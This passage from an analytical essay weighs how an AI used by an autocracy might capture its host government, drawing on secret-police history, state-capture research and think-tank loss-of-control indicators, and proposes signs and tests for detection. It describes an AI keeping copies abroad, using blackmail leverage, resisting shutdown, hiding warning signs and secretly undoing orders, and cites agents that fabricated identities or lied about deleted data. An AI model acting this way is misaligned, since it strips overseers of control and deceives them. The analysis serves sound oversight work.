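Secret-police chiefs may even be easier to remove than other powerful officials. Thomson (2024), in *Post-Stalinist Transitions, Elite Cohesion, and Coercive Agent Tenure*, compared more than 300 regime members in six communist countries of Central and Eastern Europe. Under Stalinist leaderships, secret-police chiefs and defence ministers lasted about equally long. After Stalin's death, the secret-police chiefs had significantly shorter tenures. However, these countries were all under Soviet influence, and Moscow had more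 say over their armies than over their police.

A larger collection of cases can't settle the matter either. *Purging militaries*, a dataset published in 2021, covers removals from the armed forces and security services under 566 leaders in 116 countries, so it leaves out cases in which a ruler was too afraid to remove someone. A long career is also ambiguous, since a ruler may keep a chief for 20 years out of fear or because the chief does good work.

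Secrecy biases the sample in the other direction by hiding some chiefs' leverage. If nobody had stolen the tape, historians might now describe Montesinos as Fujimori's loyal adviser. Much of what historians know about these chiefs comes from their enemies, their rivals or their own boasting. Montesinos liked to say that the president was "completely malleable", and he benefited if his clients believed it.

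### What the chiefs achieved

| Chief | Main source of leverage | Time in charge | Could the ruler remove him? | Did he steer policy? | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sejanus | Access to the emperor | About 17 years | Yes, by surprise | Yes | Executed |
| Fouché | Files and contacts | Over 9 years, in three periods | Yes, repeatedly | Sometimes | Exile |
| Hoover | Files and public standing | 48 years | Perhaps, at a high price | Mainly on domestic security | Died in office |
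| Montesinos | Recorded bribes | 10 years | Not safely | Yes | Prison |
| Beria, in 1953 | Police and files | Under 4 months | No ruler, but his colleagues could | Yes | Shot |
| Kim Jae-gyu | Armed access to the president | Nearly 3 years | Probably | Little | Hanged |
| Yagoda and Yezhov | Police and files | About 2 years each | Yes | Little | Shot |
| Abakumov | Police and files | 5 years | Yes | Little | Shot |

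The cases best support the claim that a chief who controls information can steer policy. Sejanus, Montesinos and Beria did this, and Fouché and Hoover did it within limits. There is much less evidence of chiefs whom rulers couldn't dismiss. Montesinos is a strong example and Hoover a plausible one, but even Montesinos lost his post when his secrets came out.

None of the chiefs in the table took the ruler's place, but other chiefs have, usually once the post was vacant or with the old ruler's help. Chun rose after Park's murder, and Yuri Andropov, who had run the Soviet KGB for 15 years, became leader after Leonid Brezhnev died. Vladimir Putin headed Russia's security service for about a year before Boris Yeltsin chose him as his successor.

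Control of information gave an intelligence chief something like control of the ruler only in Peru. Montesinos controlled most of what the public saw, held evidence that could bring down the president, and ran the network of bribes that kept the government in power. Sejanus could influence Tiberius but had no such hold over him, so he was safe only while the emperor trusted him.

### Whether the AI or its operators are the closer parallel

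A sheltered AI would escape several of the limits on these men, most obviously death. Hoover's hold on presidents ended when he died, and by 1975 the FBI was investigating what had happened to his office files, according to the Church Committee's exhibits. The AI could serve the head of state, then his son and grandson, and keep what it had learned about each. It could also wait longer to act than an ageing chief who wants to rule.

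Rivals would also restrain a rogue AI less than they restrained secret-police chiefs. Beria undermined Yezhov because he wanted Yezhov's job, but one copy of a model gains little by replacing another. A rival model might report the AI, but it would have the same weaknesses as any AI used to guard another.

Shutting down the AI and deleting it is roughly equivalent to arresting a chief. The threat restrains the AI only if it acts to keep itself running and has no copy elsewhere. A copy abroad could also publish the head of state's secrets after a shutdown, which would raise $r$ in the formula. Even without a copy, an AI that guards the country's networks might be able to send a recording to every officer's phone before it was shut down. The head of state would then lack Stalin's main protection, which was that a fallen chief had nobody to tell.

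The ruler would probably have supplied the recording himself. Each time he asked the AI to read a general's messages or find dirt on a minister, he would add to its file on him, as American presidents added to the FBI's files on them by making similar requests. His subjects may already assume that he is corrupt, so embarrassing stories might do him little harm, but a list of the generals he planned to arrest would be far more dangerous to him.

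Secrecy would be harder to maintain than it was for Tiberius or Khrushchev, who each prepared his move through a few trusted people without the security chief's knowledge. The head of state could still do this with paper notes and conversations in a garden, unless he had come to rely on the AI to arrange his meetings.

Like human chiefs, the AI would be restrained by its need for other people. Montesinos's network included more than 1,400 people, any of whom could have talked, and he employed staff to watch the news around the clock to check that the channels were keeping their side of the deal. The AI could do the watching itself and manage with far fewer accomplices, but it would still need guards who would refuse an order to cut its power. Sejanus and Kim both counted on armed men who then followed somebody else.

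As long as the AI follows its operators' instructions, the operators resemble the secret-police and intelligence chiefs more closely than the AI does. Like those chiefs, they are mortal, have rivals and fear arrest. The chief operator controls what the head of state receives from the AI, much as Sejanus's guardsmen controlled the emperor's letters. He could also use the AI to do the work of Montesinos's whole staff, or to organise a coup.

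His staff might be less dependent on the ruler than secret policemen usually are. In *Why Underachievers Dominate Secret Police Organizations*, Scharpf and Gläßel studied all 4,287 Argentine army officers who graduated between 1947 and 1975. Of these, 152 served in Battalion 601, the military dictatorship's main secret-police unit. An otherwise average infantry officer had about a 2.5% chance of serving there if he had graduated at the top of his class, compared with 9% if he had graduated at the bottom. The army forced out officers who were not promoted, and weak officers could save their careers by joining the battalion. In the University of Copenhagen's *Banal but brutal* (2026), an account of their later work on about 15,000 officers, Scharpf says that stalled careers also drive some officers to join coups.

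Stalin could always find another secret-police chief, but the head of state would struggle to replace the autocracy's operators because they are among the few competent engineers left in the country. Any new government would want to keep them for the same reason.

But the chief operator has a weakness that Hoover, who kept his secrets in files, didn't have. An AI with goals of its own could offer the same secrets to the chief operator's deputy or to the head of state, so the chief operator would have leverage only while the AI chose to work through him. To remove him as Stalin removed Yezhov, the head of state would need a deputy who could run the AI, and would have to hope that the AI didn't warn the chief operator first.

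## Signs that a host government has been captured

Montesinos bribed Peru's judges and politicians on behalf of the government. Elsewhere, private companies have bribed officials to get the laws they wanted, which economists call state capture. A company that buys a law is very different from an AI that runs a payment system, but research on captured states gives some idea of how to recognise a government that no longer makes its own decisions.

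### Firms that bought laws

In 1999, the World Bank and the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development surveyed nearly 4,000 firms in 22 formerly communist countries. *Seize the State, Seize the Day* (Hellman, Jones and Kaufmann, 2000) uses the answers to distinguish three ways firms get what they want from officials. In administrative corruption, a firm pays an official to bend an existing rule. In state capture, it pays officials to write the rule in its favour. A firm with influence gets favourable rules without paying anyone, usually because it is large, long established and formally tied to the state.

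For *State Capture in Transition*, Hellman and Kaufmann asked business managers whether they had been directly affected by private payments to people in parliament, the government, the courts, the central bank or the political parties. This way, they didn't have to rely on ministers to admit that they had sold laws. They compared countries by the share of firms that said yes, as they later told a South African inquiry. They also identified the "captor firms" that had made such payments.

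An observer can look for a captor that thrives while the rest of the country falls behind. Hellman and colleagues found that where capture was widespread, captor firms grew more than twice as fast as other firms and were over five times as likely to say that their property had become more secure. But the business sector as a whole grew less than half as fast as it did where capture was rare, and captor firms gained little in countries with rare capture. They estimated that capture reduced growth by about ten percentage points over three years. These figures don't prove that bribery caused the captor firms' success, because successful firms can also afford bigger bribes.

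The survey method should work fairly well for a sheltered AI. To find out whether the autocracy's finance ministry still makes its own decisions, an investigator could ask the bankers, traders and provincial governors affected by them. The economists' definition fits less well because it depends on payments, and the AI may have no money. *State Capture Analysis*, a World Bank guide to measuring the problem, uses a broader definition that includes control over resources, threats of violence and other forms of influence. That would cover an AI whose help the government can't do without.

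Capture has a stricter meaning for a sheltered AI than for firms, because the government must also have lost the power to reverse the AI's decisions. Firms that captured a state didn't necessarily remove that power. Hellman and Kaufmann, in *Confronting the Challenge of State Capture in Transition Economies*, quote Vladimir Putin telling Russia's business leaders in July 2000 that they had largely "formed this very state". The businessmen had shaped Russian law, but they couldn't stop the police from arresting the richest of them, Mikhail Khodorkovsky, three years later, or the state from then taking over most of his oil company.

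### South Africa's tax service

Hellman and Kaufmann told the South African inquiry that they knew of no other country that had studied its own capture as systematically. That study began with Thuli Madonsela, whose office investigated official misconduct. In November 2016, she reported on complaints that President Jacob Zuma had let the Guptas, a family of businessmen, influence who became a minister and who ran state companies. A commission under the judge Raymond Zondo then heard hundreds of witnesses over almost four years. According to TechCentral, it concluded that "state capture has been established". Zuma and the Guptas have denied wrongdoing.

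The commission found that a small group, with helpers inside and outside the state, had conspired to divert public resources. According to the passage the South African government quotes, the group worked largely through strategic appointments and dismissals and by changing how public bodies buy things. It also undermined oversight and manipulated what the public heard.

The tax service shows how capture looked from inside one institution. The State Capture Commission's *State Capture Established* describes how, after a new commissioner, Tom Moyane, arrived, long-serving staff were removed, compliant replacements were appointed and the service's compliance units were broken up. The State Capture Commission (2022) also found that Moyane and the consultancy Bain had colluded over a contract, that officials had avoided open competition, and that the consultants' work had served to justify changes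 that advanced the capture. Bain has denied knowingly supporting state capture. Many organisations hire consultants and reorganise departments, so a junior tax official could have seen most of this without noticing anything obviously wrong.

Parliament was slow to respond. The governing party had a large majority, so it could control the committees meant to oversee the government. The commission traces Parliament's handling of the allegations back to 2011. In September 2016, members rejected an opposition motion for an investigation, and a committee agreed to hold an enquiry only in May 2017. Daily Maverick (2022) reported that the final instalment of the commission's report left out the law enforcement agencies because Zondo considered the topic too wide.

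South Africa's capture was also incomplete. Zuma went to court to stop Madonsela's order for a commission, lost in December 2017, and set up the commission in January 2018. He resigned the next month. The courts had made a decision that badly hurt the country's most powerful man, and other officials had carried it out. No court in the imagined autocracy could do this to its head of state, let alone to his AI.

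A sheltered AI could follow the same course with less effort. It wouldn't need to put a friend in charge of the tax service if it already wrote the shortlist for the job, the specifications for new equipment and the first draft of the inspectors' report. Investigators in South Africa could trace payments, but an AI seeking more compute would leave evidence in electricity bills, chip deliveries and lists of who may give it orders.

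### Warning levels for a loss of control

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, has adapted a method that intelligence services developed early in the Cold War to warn of attacks. Analysts list what an enemy would probably do before attacking, then watch for it. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) calls each item on the list an indicator, and calls evidence that it is happening an indication.

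Their seven indicators are:

- scheming;
- manipulation;
- deception;
- self-preservation;
- acquiring resources without permission;
- competently pursuing the wrong goal;
- gradual drift in behaviour.

A scale of warning levels combines these signs, from 0, normal operation, to 5, at which the means of control have failed and corrections no longer work. The scale also has a threshold beyond which people can restore a safe state only by destructive measures.

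*What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), applied the scale to that summer's incidents, including the break-in at Hugging Face, and placed them at Level 2. The incident IST found most worrying came from a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. An agent running on Anthropic's Claude tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several online identities to pressure its maintainer, who recognised the attempt and refused. IST found three indicators in this case and still placed it at Level 2, although the scale lists three or more in a single case among the features of Level 4, so the levels evidently leave a lot to the analyst's judgement.

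IST's indicators describe how an AI behaves, so they may not show whether a government has been captured. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues distinguish losing control *of* an AI, when it gets past its safeguards, from losing control *to* an AI, when people gradually hand over their decisions. A host could be captured in the second way even if its AI passed every test of honesty. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also warn that deceptive behaviour may go unnoticed for long periods in poor or unstable states, which, much like the autocracy, have less testing and independent checking.

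*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 100 national security practitioners. They couldn't agree whether a loss of control would be visible before it mattered, according to the foreword by Jack Shanahan, a retired American general, and Philip Reiner, who heads the Institute for Security and Technology.

### What insiders might see

The signs below are inferences from the definition of capture and from the historical cases. There is no known host state to test them on. They are listed from mildest to most serious, and each has a possible innocent explanation.

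**Shutdown drills lapse.** The government used to switch off one data centre for a day every few months, but has now postponed the drill three times. The innocent explanation is that each drill disrupts more than the last. An official could find out who estimated the disruption. If engineers calculated it by hand and the government sets a new date and keeps it, the innocent explanation is probably right. If every postponement rests on the AI's own forecast, the official should worry more. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe a 2025 incident in which an AI coding assistant deleted a live database, filled it with invented records and falsely claimed that nobody could restore the original.

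**The government closes its manual fallbacks.** For example, the central bank dismisses the clerks who could run payments on paper. Governments everywhere cut idle staff to save money, so it helps to compare these cuts with what happens to other reserves. A government that also closes grain stores and spare hospital wards is short of cash, but one that keeps those open and closes only what could replace the AI needs to explain why.

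**Critics of the AI lose their posts.** Officials in an autocracy often lose their posts, so the critics' removal rate has to be compared with that of other officials. Suppose 8 of 40 senior officials have criticised the AI, and within a year 6 of those 8 lose their posts, compared with 4 of the other 32. Ordinary turnover would rarely produce a gap that large. Some of the critics may have been incompetent, so it would also matter where the evidence against the six came from and whether their successors ever refuse the AI anything.

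**Independent advice disappears.** The head of state stops receiving any analysis that the AI didn't write or edit. He may prefer the AI because it has been right more often than his analysts, but he should still be able to get a second opinion, and that opinion should sometimes disagree with the AI's. If outside experts agree with the AI, someone should meet them in person to confirm they exist, because the agent in the British test invented its supporters.

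**Officials don't carry out orders that would hurt the AI.** For example, the cabinet might vote to reduce the AI's running time and find a month later that nothing has changed. Weak governments often fail to carry out their own decisions, so one failure proves little. Suppose officials normally carry out 70% of difficult orders on time, but in a captured state they carry out only 20% of those that would hurt the AI. One failure would raise the probability of capture from 10% to about 23%, and three independent failures would raise it to about 68%. To estimate the normal rate in its own country, the government could compare these orders with equally difficult ones that don't affect the AI, such as closing a state steelworks.

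All five signs could also mean that the chief operator, rather than the AI, has captured the government. He has his own reasons to get rid of the AI's critics and avoid inspections. The head of state could appoint a new chief operator from outside the group, who owes the old one nothing, and see whether the signs persist. If they stop, the old operator was probably responsible. If they continue, the AI becomes the more likely explanation, though the new operator may be acting for the same reasons as the old one.

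### What outsiders might see

Foreign governments could watch where the country's electricity, officials and diplomatic effort went, but they would know much less about who said what in the cabinet.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | Evidence that would separate the two |
|---|---|---|
| Power and chips go to the AI before the regime's own survival needs | The ruler believes that the AI is what keeps him in power | Which gets electricity during a riot, the police headquarters or the data centre |
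| Unexplained purges | Ordinary coup-proofing | Whether the victims shared a clan or faction, or had all been able to limit the AI |
| Diplomacy protects the data centres first | They are the country's most valuable asset | Whether the ruler still refuses a better offer when he receives it in person |

A ruler's neglect of what protects him is a stronger sign of capture than his neglect of the public. Many autocracies neglect their people, so it is not unusual for one under sanctions to build a data centre while the public lacks electricity. Satellite pictures of the capital at night could show whether the barracks and the television station had lost power while the data centre stayed lit.

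Purges are the least specific of the three signs, because outsiders see that a general has vanished but seldom learn why. They could still compare the victims' jobs. If the victims included a guard commander, a power-grid manager and the only engineer who had worked with another developer's model, the purge would be hard to explain as a feud between clans.

Outsiders could also test for capture through diplomacy. Suppose the government offers a naval base in return for a promise that nobody will attack its data centres, but asks for nothing that would help the ruler himself. A foreign envoy could hand him a written offer with better terms, perhaps an end to sanctions and a safe retirement in exchange for closing one site. If he shows interest when they meet but his government rejects the offer in writing the next day, somebody or something between him and his government may have changed the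 answer, or he may have reconsidered overnight and decided that he didn't trust the envoy.

Evidence that people made the decisions can't rule out the capture of a government, because ministers in a captured government would still sign every order. An investigator has to find out whether they could have refused. Sceptics will say that people are behind whatever the AI system appears to do. The National Interest (2026) argued this about OpenAI's agents, pointing out that somebody had relaxed the safety limits, designed the test environment and given the agents a tool that reached the internet. IST's account of the same summer partly supports that argument. In every case it examined, somebody had disabled some of the safeguards, nobody was monitoring in real time, and a route to the internet existed.

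### How much a sign should count

A sign matters to the extent that it is likelier in a captured state than in one that isn't. If an observer starts with a 10% estimate of capture, the odds are 1 to 9. A sign that is four times likelier under capture multiplies the odds by four:

$$\frac{1}{9} \times 4 = \frac{4}{9}$$

Odds of 4 to 9 are a probability of 4 in 13, or 31%. A second, independent sign of the same strength raises the odds to 16 to 9, a probability of 64%.

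Signs from the same government are seldom independent. Suppose each of two signs, lapsed drills and closed fallbacks, has an 80% chance of appearing in a captured state and a 20% chance otherwise. A budget crisis could cause both. If it has already stopped the drills in a state that isn't captured, the chance that it also closes the fallbacks might be 50% instead of 20%. The second sign is then only 1.6 times as likely under capture, and it raises the estimated probability of capture from 31% to 42%.

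| Starting estimate | One sign | Two independent signs | Two signs with a common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 14% | 6% |
| 10% | 31% | 64% | 42% |
| 30% | 63% | 87% | 73% |

The starting estimate of the likelihood of capture matters as much as the signs, and nobody has a good way to choose it because there are no past cases to count. Two people could agree on everything they had seen and still disagree about whether to cut the power, but they would know that their different starting estimates were the reason.

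The absence of a sign is also evidence. With the same figures, if a government keeps holding its drills, an estimated 10% chance of capture falls to about 3%. But an AI that knew what observers were looking for could let the drills go ahead. If that reduced the chance of lapsed drills in a captured state from 80% to 30%, regular drills would lower the estimate only to 9%. Signs that an AI can easily suppress therefore lose most of their value once it knows about them. The AI in the autocracy reads a great deal and would probably find any list of such signs.

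### A costly decision against the AI

The best evidence would come from asking the government to make and enforce a decision that seriously harms the AI's interests, because the AI couldn't easily fake that.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. For a host government, this is roughly the difference between lock-in and capture. A cabinet that could remove the AI by accepting three months without pensions still has a choice, though a terrible one, whereas a cabinet that can't remove the AI whatever it sacrifices has been captured. To find out which applies in the autocracy, the head of state could order a third of the AI's chips switched to another developer's model, which would permanently take over the customs service. He would make the decision on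 paper, with people he had met in person, and send the order by courier. Engineers would read the electricity meters by hand before and after the switch. Three months later, they would check that the other model was still running customs and that the AI hadn't recovered the chips under another name.

The size of the loss matters because a disloyal AI might accept a small one to look obedient. Suppose the AI secretly has the power to block the order, but would lose 30 units by using it because that would reveal the capture. If it would lose only 5 by complying, it will comply, and the government will learn almost nothing. If it would lose 40, it does better to resist. An AI that complies anyway has given up real power, so the government gains something even if it can't be sure what the result means. The engineers have to come back and check because the AI would lose less by secretly undoing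 the decision later than by resisting openly.

The government can also fail before anybody issues an order to take chips from the AI. No guard or engineer gets the chance to disobey if the proposal never reaches the cabinet's agenda, or if the head of state changes his mind each time he discusses it with the AI. There may be an innocent explanation for this too, since taking chips from a useful system is often a bad idea. The head of state could reduce the doubt by fixing the date and size of the cut years ahead, and accepting the lost work so that he knows he is still in charge.

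Britain passed a test of this kind when it ordered Huawei's equipment out of its networks, and the Pentagon passed one when it gave up Claude during a war. Fujimori threatened to dismiss Montesinos but could not do it safely. The British and Pentagon cases are imperfect guides because Huawei and Anthropic had no hidden means of blocking the order. A pass also applies only to the year in which it happened. The autocracy would probably pass in its first year, when the ministries still had their experts, but that would be little evidence about its fifth year.

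Trying this on an AI that has nearly gained control might provoke it to act early. The head of state would be safer if he had the replacement model running and his own people at both sites before he announced anything.

### The harm of a false alarm

IST complained that reactions to the incidents of 2026 had been either very alarmist or dismissive. Either mistake could do serious damage in a host state, and the damage from a false alarm is easy to overlook.

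If the government wrongly decided that it had been captured, it would switch off its network defences, stop its own payments and probably arrest the operators, whose jobs only a few dozen people in the country can do. James Angleton's hunt for Soviet plants did similar harm to the CIA, although the CIA had other officers. Without its operators, the government would be less able to run a replacement model and would depend more heavily on any AI it switched back on.

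False alarms would also be fairly common. If officials reviewed the signs every three months and each review had a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that the government had been captured, the chance of at least one false alarm in three years would be

$$1 - 0.95^{12} \approx 46\%$$

After one or two of these, ministers would take the next warning less seriously, and it might be the correct one.

A foreign government that wrongly concluded the host had been captured might bomb its data centres, even though the host still controlled its AI. Fear of such an attack could also give the host reason to hide copies of the AI in more places, some of them abroad. The host would then lose some of the physical control that had made the accusation false.

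Some people would raise the alarm for their own purposes. A minister who wanted the chief operator's job could accuse him of serving the AI, and the developer's home government could use talk of capture to win support for an attack. Officials should ask what each accuser would gain and look for evidence from other sources.

The government can also scale its response to the probability of capture. At 31%, it could hold the postponed drill and rehire a few analysts, both worth doing even if the alarm were false. At 64%, it could make the costly decision about the customs service. The dependent host in the earlier example needed to be more than 60% sure of betrayal to justify cutting the power, so even two independent signs would only just be enough. If officials failed to carry out the customs decision and couldn't explain why, the case for sending soldiers to the circuit breakers would be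 much stronger.

A head of state might also falsely claim to have been captured. If his AI crippled a foreign hospital on his orders, he could say it had acted alone. The foreign government could offer to send engineers to help shut down the AI's data centres. A ruler who had really lost control would have good reason to let them in, though the AI might stop him from answering.
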